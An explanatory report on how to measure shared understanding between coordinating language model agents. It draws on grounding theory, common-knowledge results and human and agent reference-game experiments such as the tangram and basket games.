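# Measuring Shared Understanding Between Language Model Agents That Coordinate

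## What shared understanding is, and why success does not prove it

Two partners have a shared understanding when they interpret a message, an object or a plan in the same way and each can count on the other to do so. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this in people since the 1960s, mostly under the name "common ground", meaning what partners know or assume together, and take each other to know or assume. Whether partners understand each other is now also a question for software, because developers have language models work in pairs and teams that divide up a job by writing to each other. The models' messages tend to be polite and to the point whether or not either side has grasped what the other meant.

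Suppose one language model agent prepares a monthly report and another manages the customer database. The reporting agent messages the database agent to drop the test accounts and send the customer total. The database agent replies "got it", permanently deletes forty test accounts, and sends a count of the rest. The request was meant only to exclude those accounts from the count. The total is still correct and the report goes out on time, so anyone scoring the pair on the finished report would give them full marks. Nobody notices the misunderstanding until weeks later, when an engineer looks for the test accounts.

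### Agents and their messages

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In this report, a model is an agent when a program lets it act over several steps alongside at least one other model. The program gives the model instructions, shows it what has happened so far, carries out each action it writes, and returns the result. A message between agents is text that the program copies from one model's output into the other's input. Unless the developers arrange otherwise, neither model has access to the other's instructions or to the computation that produces its words.

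*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up of this kind. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Some of the pairs in the study were two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, running at its lowest reasoning setting. They played a reference game, in which one partner, the director, describes items so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out. The items here were pictures of baskets. Each model's prompt gave its role, the rules, and norms that people mostly follow without instruction, such as being brief and taking turns. The prompt also required a fixed output format that made the model reason in writing before it spoke or moved anything. Both models received the whole conversation so far, and the matcher also received an up-to-date picture of its board.

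### Grounding

People make the database agent's mistake too, but they have a procedure for catching it. The standard account comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-workers. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from the observation that a speaker can utter a question without succeeding in asking it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". This exchange is a repair, in which people notice and correct a misunderstanding during a conversation. The man had not succeeded in asking his question until the repair was complete.

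A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something, assuming that if the listener gives strong enough evidence of understanding, he can believe she has understood. In the acceptance phase, she gives that evidence, assuming that once he registers it, he will believe she has understood too. Together these phases make up grounding, which ends when the partners reach the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". (AI researchers also use "grounding" to mean linking words to objects.)

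At the end of a presentation, the listener may believe she is in any of four states: she noticed nothing, she noticed that the speaker said something, she heard it correctly, or she understood what he meant. The database agent received every character of its message intact, the equivalent of hearing it correctly, and replied as if it had also understood it.

Giving evidence of understanding takes effort, and people try to limit it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that partners try to minimise their joint effort rather than their individual effort. This principle of least collaborative effort explains why speakers often say something rough and let the listener help fix it. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, two people arranging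 to meet at a restaurant need less evidence if one of them will be at the bar anyway and the other's punctuality hardly matters. Zeng and colleagues mention a range from perfect accuracy in air traffic control to polite engagement in a checkout line.

The two agents in the example were in effect working to different criteria. The reporting agent had little reason to want more than a "got it", since a count is easy to redo, but an agent about to make a permanent deletion should have checked. Clark and Brennan allow for partners with unequal criteria. In their case, a father teaching his five-year-old a game keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. The father suspects that the boy may have misunderstood, but the reporting agent had no such suspicion, because the misunderstanding itself hid the fact that a deletion was at stake.

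### What counts as evidence

It would be simpler to treat silence as success, and some models of discourse do roughly that: whatever a speaker says enters the common ground unless somebody objects. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that people look for positive evidence, and they distinguished five kinds, graded "roughly from weakest to strongest":

1. Continued attention: the listener goes on looking and listening as before.
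2. The relevant next contribution: the listener moves on, for instance by answering the question.
3. Acknowledgement: a nod, "uh huh", "yeah".
4. Demonstration: the listener shows what she has understood, as with a paraphrase.
5. Display: the listener repeats the words verbatim.

This scale ranks "got it" above simply getting on with the job, which looks like the wrong order for a database agent. The order seems less odd once we consider that a next step can itself show how a message was understood. Clark and Schaefer discuss a man who asks how much a certain Norman "gets off", meaning time off, and is told "only Friday and Monday". If the reply had been six hundred pounds a month, it would have exposed a misreading. They point out that an answer gives evidence in three ways at once. The listener passes up the chance to ask for a repair, shows that she recognised a question, and reveals through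 the content of her answer part of what she took the question to be. An acknowledgement asserts understanding but doesn't show what she took the question to be.

A next action is good evidence of understanding to the extent that only the right reading would have produced it. Someone who watched the database agent run a query that skipped the test accounts without deleting them would have had better evidence that it understood than any number of "got it" replies could provide. The reporting agent saw only the total, which is the same under both readings. The total was therefore a relevant next contribution but no evidence of how the database agent had understood "drop".

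The kinds of evidence at the two ends of the scale are also much less useful between machines. Verbatim display ranks high because people mishear. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan cite, callers read the number back more than 70% of the time. Text between agents normally arrives intact and is easy to copy, so a reply of "drop the test accounts, got it" would have been consistent with both readings. Continued attention has no real counterpart between agents, because the surrounding program feeds the conversation to the model regardless. The main evidence left is demonstration, along with next steps whose content reveals something about how the agent understood the message.

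Even a good second turn may not be enough to establish shared understanding. In his introduction to *Conversational Grounding in the Era of LLMs* (2024), the booklet of a workshop at the ESSLLI summer school, David Traum reports work on therapy and teaching by Janet Bavelas and colleagues. They found that grounding in those settings needs a further turn, in which the first speaker confirms that the evidence of understanding was right. Clark and Schaefer do not require that turn, but they accept that partners can tell only in retrospect when a contribution was complete. An experimenter therefore needs to read past the acknowledgement.

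### I know that you know that I know

Grounding aims at mutual belief, which has a well-known problem. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) builds up the problem with an example set during a Marx Brothers festival. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", by which she means *Monkey Business*. She has to know which film is showing. But suppose they both read an early newspaper that listed *A Day at the Races*, and only Ann saw the correction in the late edition. Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann must also know that Bob knows which film is showing.

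In the next version, Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later notices his circle, but Bob doesn't know she has seen it. Ann knows which film is showing, and she knows that Bob knows, but he may well think she still means *A Day at the Races*. She also needs to know that he knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall then give a version with a mirror, in which a fourth condition holds and the question still fails, and they show how to construct a similar counterexample for any finite list of conditions.

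The philosopher David Lewis had used this idea in *Convention* (1969), where he argued that conventions, including language, depend on it. Lewis called it common knowledge, and Stephen Schiffer later called it mutual knowledge. Two people mutually know something when A and B both know it, A knows that B knows it, B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. Ann would never finish if she had to check each item, yet she asks her question within a few seconds.

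Clark and Marshall considered whether people check the first few items and stop. They doubted it. Anything past the fourth level, they wrote, can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry", and children of six to eight use phrases like Ann's quite well although reasoning even two levels deep is hard for them before twelve. The better solution, which they adapted from Lewis, is to find one state of affairs that supports the entire list. Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Call this situation G. It gives them mutual knowledge of the candle if three things hold:

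- both have reason to believe that G holds;
- G indicates to both that each has reason to believe it;
- G indicates to both that there is a candle.

Each level of the regress can then be derived when needed, so nobody has to work through them all. This requires assuming that the partner is attending and draws the same conclusions from the scene. The weaker the evidence, the stronger these assumptions have to be. Two agents with the same message on record are much like Ann and Bob with their candle, but it is uncertain whether the agents draw the same conclusions from the message.

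### The limit on what messages can do

Computer scientists met the same regress in networks of machines. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arranged the knowledge of a group as a ladder. At the bottom is distributed knowledge: someone who knew everything the members know would know the fact, though perhaps no single member does. Then comes somebody knowing it, then everybody knowing it. If E stands for "everybody knows", E² for "everybody knows that everybody knows" and so on, common knowledge C of a fact φ is all the levels together:

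C φ = E φ and E² φ and E³ φ and so on, without end.

These levels of knowledge make a practical difference. Suppose at least two children in a group have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. They all already know that somebody is muddy. If their father announces this to the group and then repeatedly asks who can prove that they are muddy, the muddy children can eventually work it out from the others' answers. If he had told each child the same thing privately, it would not have helped them.

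Messages that may be lost cannot give a group common knowledge, as the classic case of two generals shows. The generals are on separate hills and win only if they attack together. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. Suppose some scheme guarantees a joint attack once a certain number of messages has arrived. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost, so it was unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, until the generals attack without communicating at all, which contradicts the condition that each must be sure of the other.

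Halpern and Moses proved more generally that, where delivery is not guaranteed, a fact is common knowledge at a given moment only if it would have been common knowledge had no message arrived. For example, a clock that everyone can see may make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages arrive. The result also holds if every message is sure to arrive eventually but with no limit on the delay, and a related theorem covers systems whose timing is even slightly imprecise. They conclude that, strictly speaking, people cannot attain common knowledge of a new fact either.

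Agents can still coordinate despite these limits, because common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action and most jobs need less than that. If a channel delivers a message to everyone within a known interval, the group can reach a weaker state in which all its members learn the fact within that interval of one another. The generals cannot guarantee even that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow, but if messages are reasonably likely to arrive, they can easily make it very probable.

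The theorem has limited direct relevance to language model agents, because it concerns the delivery and timing of messages, and in the example every message arrived. Many agents also write to one shared record, and Halpern and Moses note that when processors' knowledge is based on a common memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. But in that model a processor "knows" everything that follows from its records, whether or not it ever works it out, so two agents can share a file and still interpret "drop" differently. The theorem does rule out full common knowledge as a standard for measuring shared understanding, since no finite conversation over an ordinary channel could meet it.

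### A working test

The grounding criterion, "sufficient for current purposes", is the obvious replacement, but it still gives an experimenter little to measure because mutual belief cannot be observed. Four conditions make it more usable. They combine ideas from the work above, though none of these writers offers them as a definition.

Shared understanding should depend on the partners' history. If a stranger can step in halfway and do equally well, the earlier exchange contributed nothing. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had people describe unusual figures to one partner and then to a second. They kept their short descriptions when the second partner had sat in on the first conversation as a silent participant. Their descriptions became less efficient when the second partner had not taken part, even if that partner had heard the conversation and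 seen the figures. People treat a conceptual pact, a settled way of describing something, as belonging to particular partners.

Both partners should have the same understanding of what was said. Clark and Schaefer imagine Ann saying "she's leaving" to mean that Connie is leaving her job, while Bob thinks Ann means that Connie is leaving her marriage. Each adds their own interpretation to what they suppose is common ground, and the next misunderstanding builds on this one.

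Shared understanding should include some model of what the other agent knows, which is the ability that theory of mind tests measure. Ann and Bob can both have the right film in mind and still misunderstand each other if neither knows what the other has in mind. One or two levels of this modeling, such as what Ann thinks Bob knows and what she thinks Bob thinks she knows, are probably enough for most work.

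Shared understanding should also change what the partners do. When asked, an agent might correctly state what its partner knows, then act as though it had never said so. In the example, understanding and misunderstanding differ only in what happens to forty records.

### Other ways to succeed

Pairs of agents can finish a task for reasons that have little to do with those conditions.

Shared training is the most awkward alternative explanation for success. Two instances of one model learned from the same text, so they will tend to interpret an unclear instruction the same way. Clark and Marshall's account allows for this kind of shared background. Two strangers who recognise each other as educated Americans, for example, can take the date of independence for granted. Halpern and Moses likewise mention information "inserted into" processors before they join a system. Such background is a sort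 of common ground and should not be dismissed, but the partners had it before they interacted. Zeng and colleagues draw a similar line between conventional word meanings, which a model can get from its training data, and the pacts that partners establish by interacting.

Agents can also succeed because their messages spell everything out, and this is probably common. For example, one agent might tell another to exclude the forty flagged accounts from the count, leave them in the database and return a single whole number. That instruction does not depend on a particular partner, and it is often the right message to send. But success is then evidence that the message was complete, not that the agents shared an understanding. Messages that stay long are a clue that this is happening, because partners who accumulate common ground can usually communicate with less effort as they go.

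A model with the whole conversation in its input can repeat its partner's phrase without having settled what the phrase refers to, so shared wording does not prove shared understanding. Word overlap is a tempting measure because people who understand each other do reuse each other's words, a habit researchers call lexical entrainment. Zeng and colleagues caution that overlap does not by itself imply greater efficiency, and they read it together with whether descriptions get shorter. The evidence from people is also mixed. In the ESSLLI booklet, Traum mentions a rival account in which people converge through a less conscious process of alignment. Traum also mentions a 2021 study by Clayton Rothwell and colleagues, in which a model of partners complementing each other tracked task success better than a model of partners aligning.

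Agents can also coordinate by separately observing the same surroundings. Two agents may each query the same database and arrive at compatible actions with no help from their conversation. As when the father tells each child privately, both agents have the fact, but neither knows that the other has it.

Finally, the agents may succeed because the designer coordinated them. A fixed order of turns, or a rule that one agent always checks the other's figures, can keep two agents coordinated even when they misunderstand each other. As a mild example, Zeng and colleagues wrote conversational norms into their prompts, which was reasonable because they wanted to support natural collaboration. Several of these explanations can apply to the same run, so an experiment that rules out one does not rule out the others.

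### Whether behaviour can settle it

Even if a pair of agents meets all four conditions in an experiment that has dealt with all five rival explanations, some people will still say that the agents only behave as if they understood. This objection is reasonable, because the conditions are all about conduct and no list of rival explanations is ever complete. We would also expect a system that learned from enormous amounts of human conversation to show the outward signs of understanding for some other reason. When we infer understanding from these signs in other people, we assume that their minds work much like our own, and Clark and Marshall include that assumption in their treatment of the candle. Nobody is entitled to assume this about a language model in advance.

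The usual reply is that no one has better evidence of shared understanding between people. Zeng and colleagues remark that psycholinguists cannot read minds and rely on experiments for observable evidence. People also don't seem to do what the definition of mutual knowledge describes. If Clark and Marshall are right, people use shortcuts and a few assumptions about their partner, and it is hard to see why a shortcut should disqualify a machine but not a person. This answers the objection that agents lack the proper mechanism, but it answers less well the worry that the same outward signs may have different causes in people and machines.

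Halpern and Moses accept several senses of "know". In one, a processor knows only the facts that appear explicitly in its database. In another, it knows the facts it could deduce. They mainly use a broader sense, in which a processor knows whatever is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from the present one. This sense requires no awareness or computation. Under it, even processors whose view never changes have common knowledge of everything that is always true of the system. The definition works well for proving what a network can and cannot do, but a sceptic may fairly object that a standard so easy to meet has little to do with understanding.

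Part of the disagreement is therefore about which sense of the word is meant, and experiments on conversation probably cannot settle that. Behaviour is more reliable evidence that shared understanding is absent than that it is present. If a stranger can replace one of the partners midway and nothing changes, the pair's history was not contributing to their coordination in any of these senses.

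## Reference games with people

For decades, psychologists have replaced conversation partners with strangers, usually in a reference game. A director and a matcher go through the same items several times, so whatever they agree on in one round can help in the next. Most studies of language model agents borrow this design. The simulations in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) follow it closely. Both models get the same images and the record of all earlier trials, but only the speaker is told which image is the target. The pair succeeds if the listener picks that image.

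Results with people undermined a view of reference that Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, illustrate with an account by the psychologist David Olson. In Olson's account, a speaker looks over the alternatives and chooses a description just sufficient to single one out, alone and in one step. If "the circle" and "the small figure" each fit more than one item, the speaker says "the small circle". The account leaves out who is listening and what the two people called the thing last time, so a speaker who had to pick the same figure out of the same set six times would have no reason to change the description.

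In a 1964 study by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers who kept referring to the same odd shapes used shorter and shorter phrases. An "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" might end up as "martini". In a 1966 study, Krauss and Weinheimer varied how much evidence speakers received that they were being understood. Descriptions shrank less when speakers received less of this evidence, so repetition alone did not cause the shortening.

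### The tangram task

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs gave the game the form that later researchers copied. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards showing tangram figures, which are black shapes made from seven simple pieces. The director's cards lay in a set order in two rows of six, while the matcher's lay in a random order. The director went through his figures one by one, and the two talked as much as they liked until the matcher had hers in the same order. The experimenters then pointed out any mismatches, shuffled both sets and started the next round. Eight pairs each played six rounds in about 25 minutes.

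Tangrams are useful because they have no ordinary names. In a pilot experiment with pictures of six common animals, many directors just said that number 4 was the zebra. With tangrams, directors first had to decide what each figure looked like. One director introduced a figure as a "person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". Other people saw the same figure as a ballerina.

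Directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the sixth. Errors were rare throughout, at 2%. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says something like "okay", accounted for 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last.

Some of this reduction could have come from the shrinking set of cards, since the twelfth figure needs hardly any description once the other eleven are in place. Descriptions did get shorter within the first round, by 4.6 words per position. The set shrinks just as much in the sixth round, but descriptions then shortened by only 0.4 words per position. By that round, the pairs had names that worked no matter which cards were left.

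Matchers contributed a good deal to the descriptions. In the first round, they asked for more description on 36% of placements, and on 37% they added a detail and asked the director to confirm it. Sometimes they replaced the description altogether. When one director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, the matcher asked whether he meant "the guy that's pointing to the left again". The director agreed and used her version in the next round.

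Some pairs did not arrive at a common view. One director called a figure "your monk and my machine-gun". Both partners knew which figure the other meant and that they saw it differently, so people can coordinate on an item without agreeing on how to describe it.

### Hearing every word

*Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (Schober and Clark, 1989) tested whether someone who only listens to a conversation understands it as well as the matcher does. Overhearers arranged the figures based on the same conversations. Even those who heard every word from the first round placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did, and those who started listening later, after the pair had settled on its short names, did worse still.

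The likely reason is that a director stops describing a figure once the matcher has found it. If "ice skater" is enough for the matcher, the director moves on, and an overhearer who sees a ballerina can't ask about the arms. The experiment is useful because the overhearer and matcher hear the same words, but only the matcher can influence what the director says next. Access to the transcript therefore doesn't fully make up for being unable to participate in grounding.

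Clark and Krych (2004) found a related effect when directors told builders how to assemble Lego models. Builders who worked from taped instructions made many more errors than those who could interact with the director. When directors could see the builder's workspace, they often changed a sentence halfway through in response to what the builder was doing.

A language model that reads other people's finished conversation is in roughly the same position as the overhearer. It can reread the text, which may make up for some of the disadvantage, but it can't ask questions to clear up its confusion.

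### Changing partners

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark studied the same problem from the speaker's side, asking how a director talks to someone who was listening in earlier. Directors played six rounds with one matcher and then six with another. The second matcher had spent the first six rounds in one of four places, and the director knew which. Each condition had eight groups of three people.

| Where the second matcher had been | Director's words per figure, last round with first matcher | Director's words per figure, first round with second matcher | Seconds for that first round |
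|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 |
| In another room, seeing the figures and hearing everything by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 |
| In another room, doing an unrelated task | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 |

The silent participants and the video watchers had the same information, yet directors took nearly twice as long with the watchers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that being a party to the conversation matters in itself. The comparison is not quite clean, because the video condition used students from a different university and directors could more easily tell whether someone sitting beside them was paying attention. The difference in words, unlike the difference in time, also fell just short of statistical significance.

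Hearing the conversation without seeing the figures didn't help the matchers. Directors needed about as much time with them as with complete newcomers, and used more words.

The bottom row helps to separate practice from shared history. Those directors had needed 304 seconds for their very first round, against 196 for the first round with a newcomer. Some of what they had gained was thus their own skill at describing tangrams, and it survived the change of partner. But they had got down to 48 seconds with the old partner, and most of that further gain was gone. (Part of the loss reflects the newcomer's own lack of practice with the figures.)

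Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, switched players' partners in a game with everyday objects. When the set contained several shoes, directors needed a specific term like "the loafer". Later the set contained only one shoe, so "the shoe" would have been enough, but directors often kept saying "loafer". With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "shoe". Brennan and Clark introduced the idea of a conceptual pact to explain this.

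Directors gave longer descriptions to a stranger in the tangram game and shorter ones in the shoe game. In both games, they stopped relying on the descriptions they had settled on with someone else. An experimenter who only counts words could therefore miss a pact, or draw the opposite conclusion from the shoe game.

### The game in text

Eight pairs of students is a small sample, and the students spoke aloud, which agents mostly don't do. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed 83 pairs of people who were recruited online and played the game in a chat box. The game had the same twelve tangrams and six rounds, but the director was shown one target at a time. After every choice, the director saw what the matcher had clicked and the matcher saw the right answer.

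The main results held up. Directors' messages got much shorter. Matchers chose wrongly on 20% to 23% of trials in the first round, and most pairs were close to perfect by the last, though the researchers had excluded eight pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing. The share of matchers who wrote at least one message fell from three quarters in the first round to 4% in the last.

In the first round, matchers made errors about as often when they wrote something (20%) as when they stayed silent (23%), so talking was not a reliable sign of understanding. The rates may be similar partly because matchers asked more questions about the harder figures.

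Hawkins and colleagues had enough text to examine which words disappeared. Between the first round and the last, directors dropped 94% of pronouns and 91% of words like "the" and "a", but only 59% of nouns. To test whether directors were just leaving out small words, as in a telegram, the researchers mapped the grammatical links between the words of each description and measured how far apart the dropped words were. They were 2.77 links apart on average, against at least 2.90 when a computer deleted words at random. This small but reliable difference suggests that directors dropped whole phrases, such as "with arms in front", once those phrases had become redundant.

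The words that pairs kept using tended to be the ones that distinguished a figure from the others. The most distinctive word in a first description, meaning the one the director had used for the fewest other figures, was still in use in the last round at least 24% of the time, compared with less than 7% for a word picked at random. One pair first described a figure as a person raising their arms like a choir singer and ended up calling it "choir singer".

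Directors also shortened their description of a figure more after the matcher had chosen that figure correctly than after an error. This effect did not carry over to whichever figure came next. Directors seem to have been tracking which descriptions had worked.

Finally, the wording became steadier within each pair and more varied between pairs. Several pairs settled on "ghost" or "angel" for the same figure, and many others on names that nobody else used. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some directors may have had a favourite name in mind from the start, and used long descriptions only until they could be sure that the name would work. Those directors would have ended up with the same name whoever the matcher was. Since nobody changed partners in this study, the differences between pairs don't prove that each pair developed its names together.

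### Priming or design

On Clark's account, directors choose their words for a particular partner, based on what the two of them have established. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, proposed an explanation that requires less reasoning from speakers. Hearing or saying a word makes it easier to retrieve the next time, an effect called priming. Partners who keep priming each other will converge on the same words and sentence structures, and eventually on a similar picture of the situation, mostly without thinking about what the other person knows. Pickering and Garrod allowed that people also reason deliberately about a partner, chiefly when this automatic process fails.

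The two accounts predict much the same behaviour while a pair stays together, but they differ when the partner changes, because the director's recent words are just as primed with a new partner. In the experiment with four kinds of second matcher, all the directors had spent the previous rounds using short names and had become about equally fast. If priming alone were at work, they would have kept using those names, but they came close to doing so only with the silent participants. The word counts include the director's answers to the new matcher's questions, so some of the increase may reflect the matchers' confusion more than the directors' planning. The shoe game is stronger evidence against priming alone, because directors were more likely to give up the primed word, "loafer", for a new partner.

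Listeners show signs of both processes. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had a speaker and a listener use the same names for a set of objects until the names were familiar. Then either the same speaker or a new one referred to the objects, using the old name or a new one. Listeners responded to the old name equally quickly whichever speaker used it, as we would expect if they had simply learned to associate the name with the object. But a new name slowed them down more when it came from the original speaker. Priming can't explain that difference, because the new name was equally unfamiliar in both cases.

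These experiments rule out priming as the whole explanation, though it probably contributes. They don't show that speakers consult a detailed model of what their partner knows. Horton and Gerrig have argued that a partner can act as a memory cue, so that talking to someone brings back the words associated with that person. This would make wording partner-specific with little or no reasoning about common ground. The silent participants are some evidence against the simplest form of this idea, because directors used short names with them without ever having discussed the figures with them directly. But the silent participants had sat next to the director throughout, and could have become cues that way.

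### The human pattern

As people play these games together, they use fewer words and turns while making fewer errors, or continuing to make very few. They settle on a name for each item and rely on it less with someone who wasn't part of the conversation. Researchers who test agents look for all of these patterns together, because each one alone has a simpler explanation than shared understanding.

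Accuracy can improve because the matcher is getting used to the figures. It can also be too high from the start to be informative, as in the original tangram study, where a 2% error rate left almost no room for improvement. Messages get shorter when directors get better at describing the figures, but also when they lose interest, so shorter messages are weak evidence of shared understanding unless the matcher keeps choosing correctly. Stable wording may only show that the director has a favourite name for a figure.

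Partner-specific wording is the strongest evidence of shared understanding, but it could also come from a director's habit of giving every newcomer a full description, whether or not the previous partner had understood anything. If a pair's messages shrink to a couple of words that a newcomer can't interpret, and the matcher still picks the right figure, the matcher is most likely getting the missing information from the earlier rounds.

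## Reference games with language model agents

Language models can take either role in a reference game, so researchers can compare pairs of people, pairs of agents and mixed pairs on the same items. Zeng and colleagues ran their basket game with 32 pairs of people, 18 pairs of agents, 22 pairs in which a person directed an agent, and 17 in which an agent directed a person. The agent was always GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to "none". If agents build up common ground as people do, their descriptions should get shorter from round to round while their accuracy rises or stays high.

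### The basket game

The game followed Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram task, but with pictures of twelve baskets, four rounds instead of six, and a chat window instead of speech. A few extra baskets on the matcher's side kept the last choices from being obvious. (Zeng and colleagues report four extras, but their prompts number the matcher's options from 1 to 18, which implies six.) Partners kept the same roles throughout and saw their score after each round.

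To measure lexical entrainment, the researchers compared the content words in each description of a basket with those in the description from the round before:

overlap = number of content words the two descriptions share ÷ number of content words in the newer one

Suppose a director first says "the tall round basket with a dark handle" and in the next round says "the tall basket with a thin dark rim". The second description has five content words (tall, basket, thin, dark, rim), and three of them appeared in the first, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. If the director had said "tall dark basket" instead, the overlap would be 3/3, or 1. Repeating the whole first description would also score 1, so the researchers consider overlap together with length.

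Pairs of agents produced these averages:

| Round | Accuracy | Words in the whole conversation | Turns | Words in the descriptions | Overlap with previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 1,355 | 29.5 | 446 | – |
| 2 | 90.1% | 1,403 | 30.2 | 437 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 1,422 | 30.2 | 420 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 76.6% | 1,384 | 28.4 | 446 | 0.6 |

The agents fell from about eleven correct baskets out of twelve to about nine, and wrote as much at the end as at the beginning. Pairs of people started lower, at about 80%, and finished above 90%. In the first round they used about a third as many words as the agents, and they used about 75 fewer with each round after that. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, a name that came partly from the matcher. A director in another pair called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which a newcomer would not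 understand.

Agent matchers typically repeated the whole description back and asked the director to confirm a detail. One pair was still doing this in the fourth round for a picnic basket that the matcher had placed correctly every time.

Mixed pairs did worse, especially when the agent directed. Their accuracy began at about 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. In one of these conversations, a person asked about the band under a basket's rim in the first two rounds and placed the basket correctly both times. In the third round, the agent described a different basket, shaped like a cat's head. In the fourth, it described one that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the agent replied "Got it" and said the basket was correct for the current position too, which caused another error. Matchers rated how much the collaboration improved at 2.1 out of 5 on average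 with an agent director, compared with 4.9 with a human director.

When a person directed an agent, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and did not improve. These pairs also used the most words and turns. Some people tried to adapt. One director adopted the agent's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket and eventually stopped mentioning its red eyes, but the agent brought them up again.

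### Testing the conclusion

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". Their results support something weaker.

The flat word counts show that the agents didn't use their history to shorten their descriptions, but the agents may still have built up a shared understanding. People shorten descriptions because talking takes effort, and a model has no comparable reason to save words. An agent could know which basket its partner will pick on hearing "picnic" and still write out the full caption.

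Falling accuracy is more serious, but misunderstanding wasn't the only cause. In later rounds, the agent directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The score depends on the sequence, so a matcher who understood every description would still lose points. The agents could also read the earlier conversations but not see the earlier pictures again. People couldn't look back at those pictures either, but they could remember them. The researchers also told both models that feedback from previous rounds "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although they then told the director that the baskets were in a new order. A model that took the first statement literally would have had good reason to write new descriptions.

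The follow-up runs with reasoning turned on are the clearest problem for the conclusion. At the low, medium and high settings, pairs of GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% or 100% in eleven of twelve rounds, and 83.3% in the other. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground here because accuracy didn't improve steadily. But a pair that starts with at most one basket wrong has almost no room to improve. At the high setting, the director's descriptions also shrank by about half, from 663 words in the first round to 327 in the last, while the whole conversation shrank only from 1,981 words to 1,809. These results at least hint at common ground, but they can't establish a trend, because the researchers ran each condition at most twice and a single misplaced basket in one run lowers accuracy by 8.3 points.

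Some of the evidence for a deficit still holds. Agent directors often added new details to a description that had already worked, which a speaker keeping track of the partner's understanding would have little reason to do. Agents also did much worse when paired with a different model. Pairs that combined GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever model directed. Pairs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8.3% with one model directing and 62.5% with the other. Each of these results again comes from one or two runs, but they suggest that the high scores of identical agents are due in good part to their shared training.

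### Four measures of a conversation

Accuracy and word counts can thus point in different directions, and Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, proposed scoring conversations on four measures:

- Grounding efficiency sets the pair's score on the task against the words and turns it needed.
- Content alignment is how well a description fits its picture, as judged by CLIP, a model that scores captions against images. A second version subtracts the average score for the same description against the other pictures, so it rewards details that single out the target.
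- Lexical adaptation uses the word novelty rate, a measure from Hua and Artzi's *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024). It counts the words that a speaker has added or swapped since the last description of the same item, relative to the description's length, and ignores words that the speaker has dropped.
- Human-likeness is the statistical distance between a model's dialogues and people's, after a program has turned each dialogue into a list of numbers.

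The researchers applied these measures to PhotoBook, a game in which each player sees three photographs and has to work out which of them the partner also has. Pairs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played 50 three-round games, which the researchers compared with recorded games between people.

| Players | Score (out of 18) | Words per game | Turns per game | Distance from human dialogue |
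|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 63% |

People took many short turns, while the models took a few long ones. Game scores rose over the rounds for people and GPT-4o-mini and fell for the other two models. According to CLIP, people's descriptions matched the pictures least well, and the match worsened as the game went on, yet people had the best game scores. They were dropping details their partners no longer needed, which lowers the result on a measure that favours full captions. Word novelty fell for every kind of pair, but most steeply for people. That result is somewhat uncertain for the models, because the program that located descriptions in their dialogues missed nearly half of them.

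The human-likeness score seems the least useful for judging shared understanding. It measures how a dialogue reads, and GPT-4o-mini came closest to people on it despite scoring lower on the task than GPT-4.1.

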